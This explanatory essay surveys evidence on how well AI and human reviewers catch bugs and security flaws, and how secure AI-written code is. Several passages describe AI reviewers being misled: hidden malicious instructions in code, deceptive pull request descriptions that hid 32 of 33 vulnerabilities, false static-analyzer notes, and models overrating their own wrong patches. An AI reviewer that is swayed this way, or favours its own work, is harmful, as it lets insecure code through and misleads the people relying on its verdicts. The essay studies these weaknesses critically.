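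On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People had already caught all of these mistakes once, so they were probably easier for people to find. CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs than human contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did.

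Vulnerability finders scored well in early tests, but much of the test data was mislabeled or duplicated. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), a model with an F1 score of 68% on an older dataset scored 3% on PrimeVul, a cleaner collection of C and C++ functions released that year.

Vulnerable functions are rare in PrimeVul, as they are in real code. *VulTriage* (2026) reports that 4,862 of the 175,797 functions in PrimeVul's training data are vulnerable. A model that called every function safe would be right 97% of the time. PrimeVul therefore includes a stricter score, the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the clean ones. At looser limits, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier calculation for static analyzers.

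PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, and a model has to judge both correctly to get the pair right. In a small pilot for *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat got 10 of 30 pairs right, while guessing randomly on each function would average 7.5. Its statements about individual lines were almost always correct. Its errors were omissions and bad judgments about whether the code was safe.

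### What AI reviewers find in pull requests

Two benchmarks from 2026 test AI reviewers on real pull requests. For *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 comments from human reviewers into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. An AI tool reviews the pull request, a coding agent revises the code as the tool suggests, and the test shows whether the revision resolves the human reviewer's concern.

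In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that were discovered after a change was merged. For each of 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, they traced the lines that the fix changed to the pull request that had introduced those lines, then asked AI agents to review that pull request.

| Problems to find | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by human reviewers | Claude Code | 32.1% |
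| | Devin | 24.8% |
| | PR-Agent | 23.1% |
| | Codex | 20.1% |
| In code that maintainers merged | GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 33.7% |
| | GPT-5.2, revising its own review | 33.0% |
| | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

The best AI reviewers found about a third of the problems in the first benchmark, all of which human reviewers had caught, and about a third of the bugs in the second, all of which maintainers had merged. Because the problems were selected this way, neither benchmark can show whether people or AI systems review better. A team that adds such an AI reviewer to its human ones should catch more bugs, but a team that replaces its human reviewers could miss many of the problems it catches now.

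The scoring in the first benchmark is somewhat harsh. About 82% of its tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so they may pass only one particular fix. In one case, Claude Code noticed that a database field was too short and suggested a longer limit, but it failed because the human reviewer had wanted no limit. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%.

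Most of the other comments weren't false alarms. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 AI comments by hand and judged 84% useful. Pereira and colleagues used language models to sort the comments into those that described the known bug, other valid suggestions, and the rest. Counting the first two groups as useful, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, although it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer who judged the tool by its comments would get a good impression of it despite the bugs it missed.

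These usefulness figures depend on who judges the comments. Three expert developers labeled 60 of them, and their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of those 60 comments. Precision is lower when a report has to identify an actual error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a GPT model reviewing code found 40.0% of the errors, and 35.6% of its reports were correct.

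In *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium-severity ones, while GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. Letting a model criticize and revise its own review raised detection on the same benchmark by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge. The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), had found that this also produced more comments that were useless, but in the later version the comments became more useful. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 pull requests in which combining several reviews raised the F1 score by up to 44%.

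### What developers report about their own reviewers

Companies that sell AI reviewers have data from far more pull requests than any benchmark includes. All the figures in this part come from those companies.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Like Coverity, they accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. A comment is worth making if

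P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should report it when at least 21% sure that it is real. If the bug would take 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A reviewer that uses the same threshold for every bug will fail to report some possible serious flaws that were worth checking.

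OpenAI says that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For pull requests written entirely by Codex, the figure is 46%. These percentages don't measure precision, because an author may ignore a correct but trivial comment or act on a wrong one. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes, but gives no number.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that verifying code can take less computation than generating it, because one well-chosen check may show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change often takes a broad search. In their experiment, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. However, the known bugs came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier AI reviewer. The test therefore mostly left out bugs that AI reviewers tend to miss, which makes it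 better evidence of how much computation review takes than of how accurate review is.

Anthropic's code reviewer uses several agents to search a pull request for bugs in parallel, then tries to verify each bug before reporting it. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review takes about 20 minutes, and the tool reports problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. InfoQ (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that 54% of its pull requests received substantive review comments after it adopted the tool, up from 16% before.

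Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true share may be higher because an engineer who ignores a finding may not bother to mark it. Google's stricter standard for static analyzers counts ignored warnings as failures, and nearly half of OpenAI's comments might fail it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many defects remain in changes that their AI reviewers passed, which is the number most relevant to safety.

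### Reviewers swayed by authorship and description

A model may judge code more leniently if it has just written it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. When a model rated its patches in a new conversation, there was a 99% chance that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests got a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that failed. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated each patch in the same response. The model mostly overrated its wrong patches.

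Models reviewed code differently when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference. Starting a new conversation for the review is an easy way to reduce the problem.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) provides more evidence that models don't favor their own code just because they recognize it. Five models scored between 49% and 58% when asked whether they had written a given program, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did prefer its own solutions when it compared two programs, but the preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and other stylistic features, so it was probably a preference for how the code was presented.

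What people say about the code also influences AI reviewers. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested the effect of mentioning the author's reputation, describing the task in a reassuring or alarming way, and supplying an earlier verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that all eight models in that study were susceptible. The hints mainly made the models more or less likely to flag code, without making them better at telling good code from bad.

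In the main experiment of *Trusting the Tool*, models received notes about the code that were presented as output from a static analyzer. A false assurance that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about missing checks did little harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

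If a pull request for the invoice endpoint said that customers could request only their own invoices, an AI reviewer might accept the claim instead of testing it. An attacker could write such a claim on purpose. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment in which carefully written pull request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in commercial use. It also cites a study of 100 samples in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger seems to depend on the attack and the system.

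### Large searches for vulnerabilities

AI systems have nevertheless found many real vulnerabilities. The US military research agency DARPA finished its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to search open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted.

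Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable memory error in the database program SQLite in 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025, Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities that the agent had found in widely used software. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. In April, Mozilla said the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

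Models do well on Firefox and badly on PrimeVul partly because the models have improved and partly because the job is different. A model tested on PrimeVul sees one function and has to judge whether it is vulnerable, even if the answer depends on code elsewhere in the program. An agent searching Firefox can read the surrounding code, run the program, and drop any suspicion it can't confirm, and nobody counts the vulnerabilities it misses. Finding 271 flaws is impressive however many remain, but users need to know how many remain to judge whether the browser is secure.

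### Confirming a flaw by demonstration

Many of these searches depend on demonstrating the bug. If an agent suspects a memory error, it can write an input that should trigger the error and run the program on that input with a memory sanitizer. If the program crashes, the agent sends the input to the maintainer, who can reproduce the crash without trusting the agent.

Automatic testing makes even a very unreliable finder useful. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 10 are real. At ten minutes per report, judging them all would take a programmer about 167 hours. If a computer can test all 1,000 and pass on only those that cause a crash, the programmer reads about ten.

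A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the software. An agent can write a small program that calls an internal function with values the real software would never pass to it, causing a real crash that no attacker could cause. A person still has to check whether the faulty code is reachable and decide how much harm an attacker could do. A failed demonstration doesn't prove that the code is safe either, since the agent may have tried the wrong input.

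Other flaws are harder to demonstrate:

- Anyone can show that one customer receives another's invoice. The demonstration proves a vulnerability only if somebody confirms that the shop forbids this.
- The timing leak in the password check may take thousands of measurements to demonstrate.
- The back door with the hashed secret number is visible in the code, but nobody who lacks the number can open it.
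- A program may use an outdated encryption method that no one has the computing power to break today. The maintainer has to judge the risk from published research.

When an AI system reports a missing permission or a mistake in a program's design, a person or another model has to assess its argument, so false alarms again take a lot of work to rule out. Success at finding memory-safety flaws therefore doesn't show how well AI systems find these other flaws.

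### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He thinks agents can now find defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes to colleagues more cheaply than people can. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the author of a change often waits more than a day for a response.

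He doesn't think having AI write code and people review it is a safe compromise. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, and the code usually looks plausible and passes its tests. He expects tired reviewers to approve it without reading it carefully, which would create a false sense of security. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky. People would also review unusual design decisions and code that a named person must legally take responsibility for.

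I think his warning about rubber-stamping is more convincing than his case for AI reviewers. If people review AI-written code badly, it doesn't follow that agents review it well. His main evidence for agents' abilities is their scores on SWE-bench, which measure whether they can write patches. Audits have also found that those scores count many wrong patches as successes. He calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take about 20 minutes, and models can give different answers about the same code.

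The model that writes the code and the model that reviews it may also make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family miss similar errors because their training is similar. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also can only check the code against itself. Monperrus acknowledges this danger and suggests using several agents, possibly based on different models, and merging a change only if they all approve.

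The results from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check of how much using several tools would help. If the four tools had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 69% of the problems, but they found only 41.5%. Knight and Leveson saw a similar pattern in their students' programs, which tended to fail on the same inputs. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole gap, because some tests were hard for any tool to pass. Still, a team that assumed independence would greatly overestimate the protection it got from four reviewers.

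*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested different pairs of writers and reviewers. The reviewer could change the code, so it might fix a failing program or break a working one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failures repaired | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

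GPT-5.5 gained a little more from Claude's review than from its own, but Claude's code got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed it. If shared blind spots were the main problem, a different reviewer should have helped both writers. Claude was the stronger writer on these tasks, so the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

OpenAI found that its reviewer caught a smaller share of known bugs in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model, than in code written by people. The reviewer and Codex may tend to miss the same kinds of bugs. Codex may also have fixed the easy bugs before submitting its code, leaving harder ones for the reviewer.

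Independent review is not yet the usual practice. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI system had reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, though one product can use several models. People may also have reviewed some of these pull requests.

Monperrus would keep human review for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given, so his plan also depends on recognizing those changes. The invoice endpoint is one of them, because nobody wrote down the ownership rule. But it looks like a routine feature, and an agent that misses the rule has no reason to flag the change for human review.

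## Experiments on how many defects human reviewers find

Having a person review a risky change helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. To measure how often reviewers notice defects, researchers plant some in code, ask programmers to review it, and count how many each programmer reports.

Earlier evidence came from ordinary projects. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described formal inspections, in which a small team with assigned roles reads the code and then meets to go through it. After one insurance company's program had been in use for six months, 46 defects per thousand lines of code were known, and inspections of the design and code had found 38 of them, or 82%. That percentage leaves out any undiscovered defects. If there were another 20 per thousand lines, the inspections found only 58%.

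Most teams have since dropped the inspection meeting. Tian notes in *Software Quality Engineering* (2007) that inspectors find most defects while preparing alone, which is roughly how people review a pull request.

### Reading compared with testing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) reports an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs, using three methods. Code readers worked out what each piece of the program did, combined their findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, and structural testers chose inputs until every statement had run.

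The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and found them faster. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* gives the advantage as about 80% more faults per hour, citing this experiment and another paper. The students were no faster at reading than at testing, and one of the two student groups found about the same number of faults with all three methods.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about which method is better. In a pooled analysis of a series of similar experiments, both kinds of testing beat reading. Runeson and Andrews found that testers detected more defects, while inspectors traced a larger share of theirs to the underlying mistake in the code. They also found that the two methods catch different defects, which is a good reason to use both. In Basili and Selby's experiment, readers did best on mistakes in how parts of a program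 pass data to each other, and functional testers did best on mistakes about which branch the program should take.

### Security flaws that reviewers miss

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false positives.

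Those developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, but someone reviewing an ordinary pull request may not be thinking about security. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. The instructions didn't mention security. For 80 reviewers, the change pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. For the other 66, it accepted a number without checking that it was within an allowed range, so an employee could enter a negative number and benefit from it.

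Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers (65%) reported the SQL injection, but 14 of the 66 (21%) reported the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues describe the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds. The share of reviewers who found the injection was about three times the share who found the unchecked number.

Both flaws come from trusting what a user types. Programmers learn to recognize SQL injection from textbooks, but they could notice the unchecked number only by imagining what a dishonest employee might enter. The shop's missing ownership check is more like the unchecked number, because nothing in the code looks wrong.

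Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. In total, about two thirds of the reviewers who received the unchecked number never found it.

The injection results suggest that some reviewers know enough to find a flaw but don't think to look for it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this by having 150 people review a code change that registers users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' private data to a log when an error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure.

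| What reviewers received | Found the private data in the log | Found the insecure hash function |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| An instruction to look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

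A short instruction raised detection by at least 40 percentage points for both flaws. The checklists did not significantly improve detection further, although both included questions that pointed to the flaws. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The instruction takes almost no effort to give, so teams have good reason to try it. However, the reviewers received it once, for one change, and it might have less effect by the hundredth pull request. It may also draw attention away from other problems. In the 2021 experiment, the code contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 reviewers found on their first reading. Nobody found it on the second reading, after the security warning.

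Someone who adds a flaw on purpose can place and disguise it to make reviewers likely to miss it, so detection rates for deliberate flaws may be lower than any of these.

### Reading speed, size and order

Reviewers find more defects when they read slowly. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analyzed records of several hundred programs whose developers had reviewed their own code. Reading speed affected the share of defects they found, even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught more than half the defects. At that speed, a thousand lines from a coding agent would take a reviewer at least five hours.

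The evidence that reviewers miss more defects in larger changes is weaker. SmartBear, a company that sells review tools, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, because reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes. But nobody knew how many defects each change contained, and large changes may include more routine code with fewer defects.

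The order of the files can also affect whether reviewers find a defect. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues planted two defects in different files and varied which file 106 participants saw first. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half the reviewers would find it in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference to whether participants found the other defect.

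Attempts to make reviewers more thorough have had mixed results:

- Comments that another reviewer has already made can help people find kinds of bugs they would otherwise overlook, according to an experiment with 85 participants.
- Turning review into a game had no effect on its quality in an experiment in which 183 students wrote 915 reviews.
- General checklists helped in some experiments and made no significant difference in others. In three studies with a total of 60 developers at Bosch Telecom, reviewers did better when they read the code from an assigned perspective, such as a tester's, than when they used a checklist.

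### What reviewers write about

Most code review comments are about something other than defects, even though developers often give finding defects as the main reason for review. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) classified 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 29% suggested improvements to the code, while only 14% concerned defects. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius found that 77% of the issues reviewers raised affected how easy the code would be to understand and change, and 23% affected what it did. According to research that Braz and colleagues cite, only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws.

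These percentages don't show how many defects reviewers miss. A reviewer could report the only two bugs in a change and add eight comments about variable names. Only 20% of the comments would then concern defects, even though the reviewer missed none.

Reviewers' accounts of their own habits are also unreliable. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they focus on during code review, and only nine mentioned security. Once prompted about it, 111 said they always consider it.

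Rajshakhar Paul and colleagues (2021) compared 516 code reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had let one through, all from Chromium OS, an operating system project led by Google. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect if the review took longer, and less likely if the change touched many directories. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of security defects that reviewers catch, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and neither could include defects that nobody has discovered.

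### Estimating how many defects remain

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many defects a change contains, but two separate reviews can give an estimate. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, catch a second batch, and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose Ana finds 12 defects in a change. Ben, working separately, finds 10, and 6 of them are also on Ana's list. Ana found 6 of Ben's 10, so if Ben's defects are typical, she finds about 60% of all defects. Her 12 are then 60% of the total, which must be about 20. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number they have in common, the estimated total N is

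N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Ana and Ben have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. If they had 5 defects in common, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 remaining. If they had 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 2 remaining.

The method also assumes that the reviewers miss defects independently. Suppose the change contains another 10 flaws, such as missing ownership checks, that neither Ana nor Ben would ever notice. Their lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20, although there would be 30 defects, 14 of them unfound. Defects that are merely harder to find also make the estimate too low, but by less, because the easy ones appear on both lists and increase the overlap.

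If the reviewers look for different things, their findings overlap less and the estimate of unseen problems may be too high. This could easily happen with a person and an AI reviewer. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. About 40% of the many other issues it reported were meaningful. With so little overlap, the formula would give a very large number of unseen problems, even though the overlap is small partly because people and ChatGPT comment on different things.

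### Reviewers who start from an AI review

If people and AI models find different problems, a person who starts from an AI review should find more than either would alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, mostly code that was hard to maintain but also some bugs. Developers started with no review, a review by GPT-4, or a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves and presented as the work of an AI.

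| Starting point | Typical share of planted problems reported | Average number of issues reported | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 42 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 50 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, the same share of problems they found when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. Instead they reported 50%, and tended to comment on lines that GPT-4 had pointed out. They reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. The differences in time could be due to chance.

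This looks like automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The developers dropped about a fifth of the issues GPT-4 raised, but they seem to have searched less for issues it had missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their own comments before they see the AI's.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred to receive the AI review at the start of a review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

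The experiment by Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews for each starting point and used GPT-4, which is now obsolete. The results for the complete review suggest that people would benefit from a much better AI reviewer. But that review contained no mistakes, so the results don't show whether people would notice when a usually excellent reviewer is wrong.

In other experiments, AI tools helped reviewers. OpenAI's contractors wrote more thorough reviews when they started from CriticGPT's critique. In *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024), 22 developers looked for vulnerabilities in six short pieces of code, and those with an AI tool were faster and more accurate than those who relied on their own knowledge and web searches. An AI tool may help most when the reviewer doesn't know the relevant kind of flaw. Short examples also leave reviewers little code to neglect beyond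 what the tool flags.

Two company studies found no clear drop in human reviewing when AI was introduced. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced an AI reviewer, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at changes when they could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. They felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The extra time disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them only to the code's authors.

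Developers worry about automation bias anyway. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers were often concerned that relying too much on AI made reviews shallower. Respondents suggested useful ways to deal with the other severe problems, such as inaccurate comments, but not with this one.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

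Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives four reasons why people may miss defects in AI-written code:

1. Programmers who write a change themselves have to understand the surrounding code, or the change won't work. They can approve an AI's change without understanding it.
2. People with little skill tend to overestimate it, so junior programmers are more at risk.
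3. People think they understand how things work better than they do.
4. Language models produce code that looks right even when it is wrong, and automation bias makes people trust it.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labeled code for longer, by up to 60% for one of the more complex pieces. This is the opposite of what we would expect if automation bias made people careless about AI-written code. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length, which suggests that they didn't read the labeled code more closely, although many said they had. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the reviewers found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

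In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Telling them that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings or on how many comments they made. Telling them that the author was senior made them rate identical code as slightly better and more secure, but didn't change the number of comments. Almost all of these engineers used AI themselves. Butler and colleagues cite research at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers who had not adopted AI rated authors who used it as less competent.

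Neither experiment supports the idea that an AI label makes reviewers careless. The automation bias Tufano and colleagues found came from an AI review that included locations to check, which a label on the code doesn't provide.

The evidence on how well reviewers judge their own performance is mixed. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people with more years of programming experience were more confident in their reviews but no better at finding the planted problems. This supports Spinellis's warning about overconfidence but not his view that juniors are most at risk. In Basili and Selby's experiment, code readers estimated the share of faults they had found more accurately than the testers did.

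Spinellis's point about understanding also applies to a colleague's code, which a reviewer can approve without understanding. But the colleague normally had to understand the code to write it. If an AI wrote the change and the reviewer only skims it, perhaps nobody on the team understands it.

His claim that mistakes in AI-written code look more plausible is harder to assess. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that the AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Simpler code might make flaws easier to see or make reviewers relax. To test this, researchers could collect mistakes that occurred naturally in AI and human solutions to the same tasks, hide who wrote each solution, and compare how many of each group's mistakes reviewers find. Khojah and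 colleagues and Butler and colleagues instead changed only the authorship label on the same code. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

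## Experiments on insecure AI suggestions and developers' confidence in them

A careless review can do more harm if AI-written code is often insecure. It also matters whether developers doubt the code they asked for, because they usually have the first chance to notice a flaw.

### How often working code is insecure

GitHub Copilot began as an assistant that suggests the next lines while a programmer types. In a 2022 study, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave it unfinished programs in which a security mistake was possible, and about 40% of its suggestions contained one. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on the HumanEval exercises, where a scanner found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers. Most of those exercises involve no secrets or hostile users. Ordinary programming mixes both kinds of task, so neither figure is the rate for everyday work.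 *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

Newer benchmarks check that code works as well as whether it is secure, because a program that refuses every request may be very secure. BaxBench, which Mark Vero and colleagues published in 2025, has models write the server side of small web applications, tests whether the applications work, and then attacks them. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

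SusVibes, also from 2025, uses 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of them, but the code was also secure for only 10.5%, or about one in six of the working solutions. On SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 tasks in C and C++, the best agent wrote working and secure code for 23.8%, according to NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week*. That figure doesn't show how many of the other programs worked but were insecure.

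These benchmarks don't show that people write safer code than AI, because SusVibes uses requests that human programmers had already carried out insecurely, and SecureVibeBench also starts from past vulnerabilities. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of the same sort, in which Copilot reproduced the human programmer's vulnerability in about a third of cases. That result doesn't show that Copilot is safer than people, because the researchers picked only cases that people got wrong.

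### Veracode's four kinds of flaw

Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, regularly publishes the share of programming tasks that models complete securely when nobody mentions security. The average was 55% in its first report and 56% a year later in the summer edition, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). According to Veracode (2026), the average in October 2026 was 62%, and the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, scored 73%.

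The test covers four kinds of flaw, and results for them differ enormously:

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Secure answers, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption or hashing | 87% |
| SQL injection | Run commands on the database | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Write false entries in the program's log | 12% |

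The overall score depends heavily on Veracode's choice of flaws. Models would have scored about 85% if the company had tested only the first two, and about 14% if it had tested only the last two. The test also leaves out missing permission checks, so the faulty invoice endpoint could count as secure.

The top score has risen more slowly than Veracode's announcement suggests. The company presents 73% as a record, up from 68% in July 2026, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on an 80-task version of the test, where one percentage point is less than one task.

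The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) reports that cross-site scripting accounted for most of it, with secure answers rising to 18%. But a rise from 15% to 18% in one of four equally weighted categories would add less than one point to the average, which rose by six. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the choice of models may explain part of the change.

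Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal told TechRadar that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner is better than an expensive model with no checking. He may be right, but the benchmark measures only the models, so it doesn't test his claim about the scanner.

### Which flaws remain in whole applications

In July 2026, Theori, another security company, looked for a wider range of flaws in 28 applications. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes the study. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 27 small applications, some of them URL shorteners built from a careful specification and the others message boards built from a casual request. The last application was Gnuboard, a large and mature message-board program that an AI system rewrote to make it more secure.

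Theori scanned everything with its own product, Xint, and got 8,827 detections. Removing duplicates left 513, of which Theori confirmed 434 (85%), so the small final count doesn't mean that nearly all the alarms were false. It is not entirely clear what Theori means by "confirmed", because it writes that demonstrations proved the flaws exploitable, but its list of caveats adds that nobody ran them as live exploits.

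| Kind of flaw | 27 small applications (196 flaws) | Rewritten Gnuboard (238 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Letting users exhaust the server's resources | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Missing or wrong permission checks | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |

Theori had expected many injection flaws and concludes that they barely showed up. This is true of the small applications, but injection made up about a sixth of the flaws in Gnuboard.

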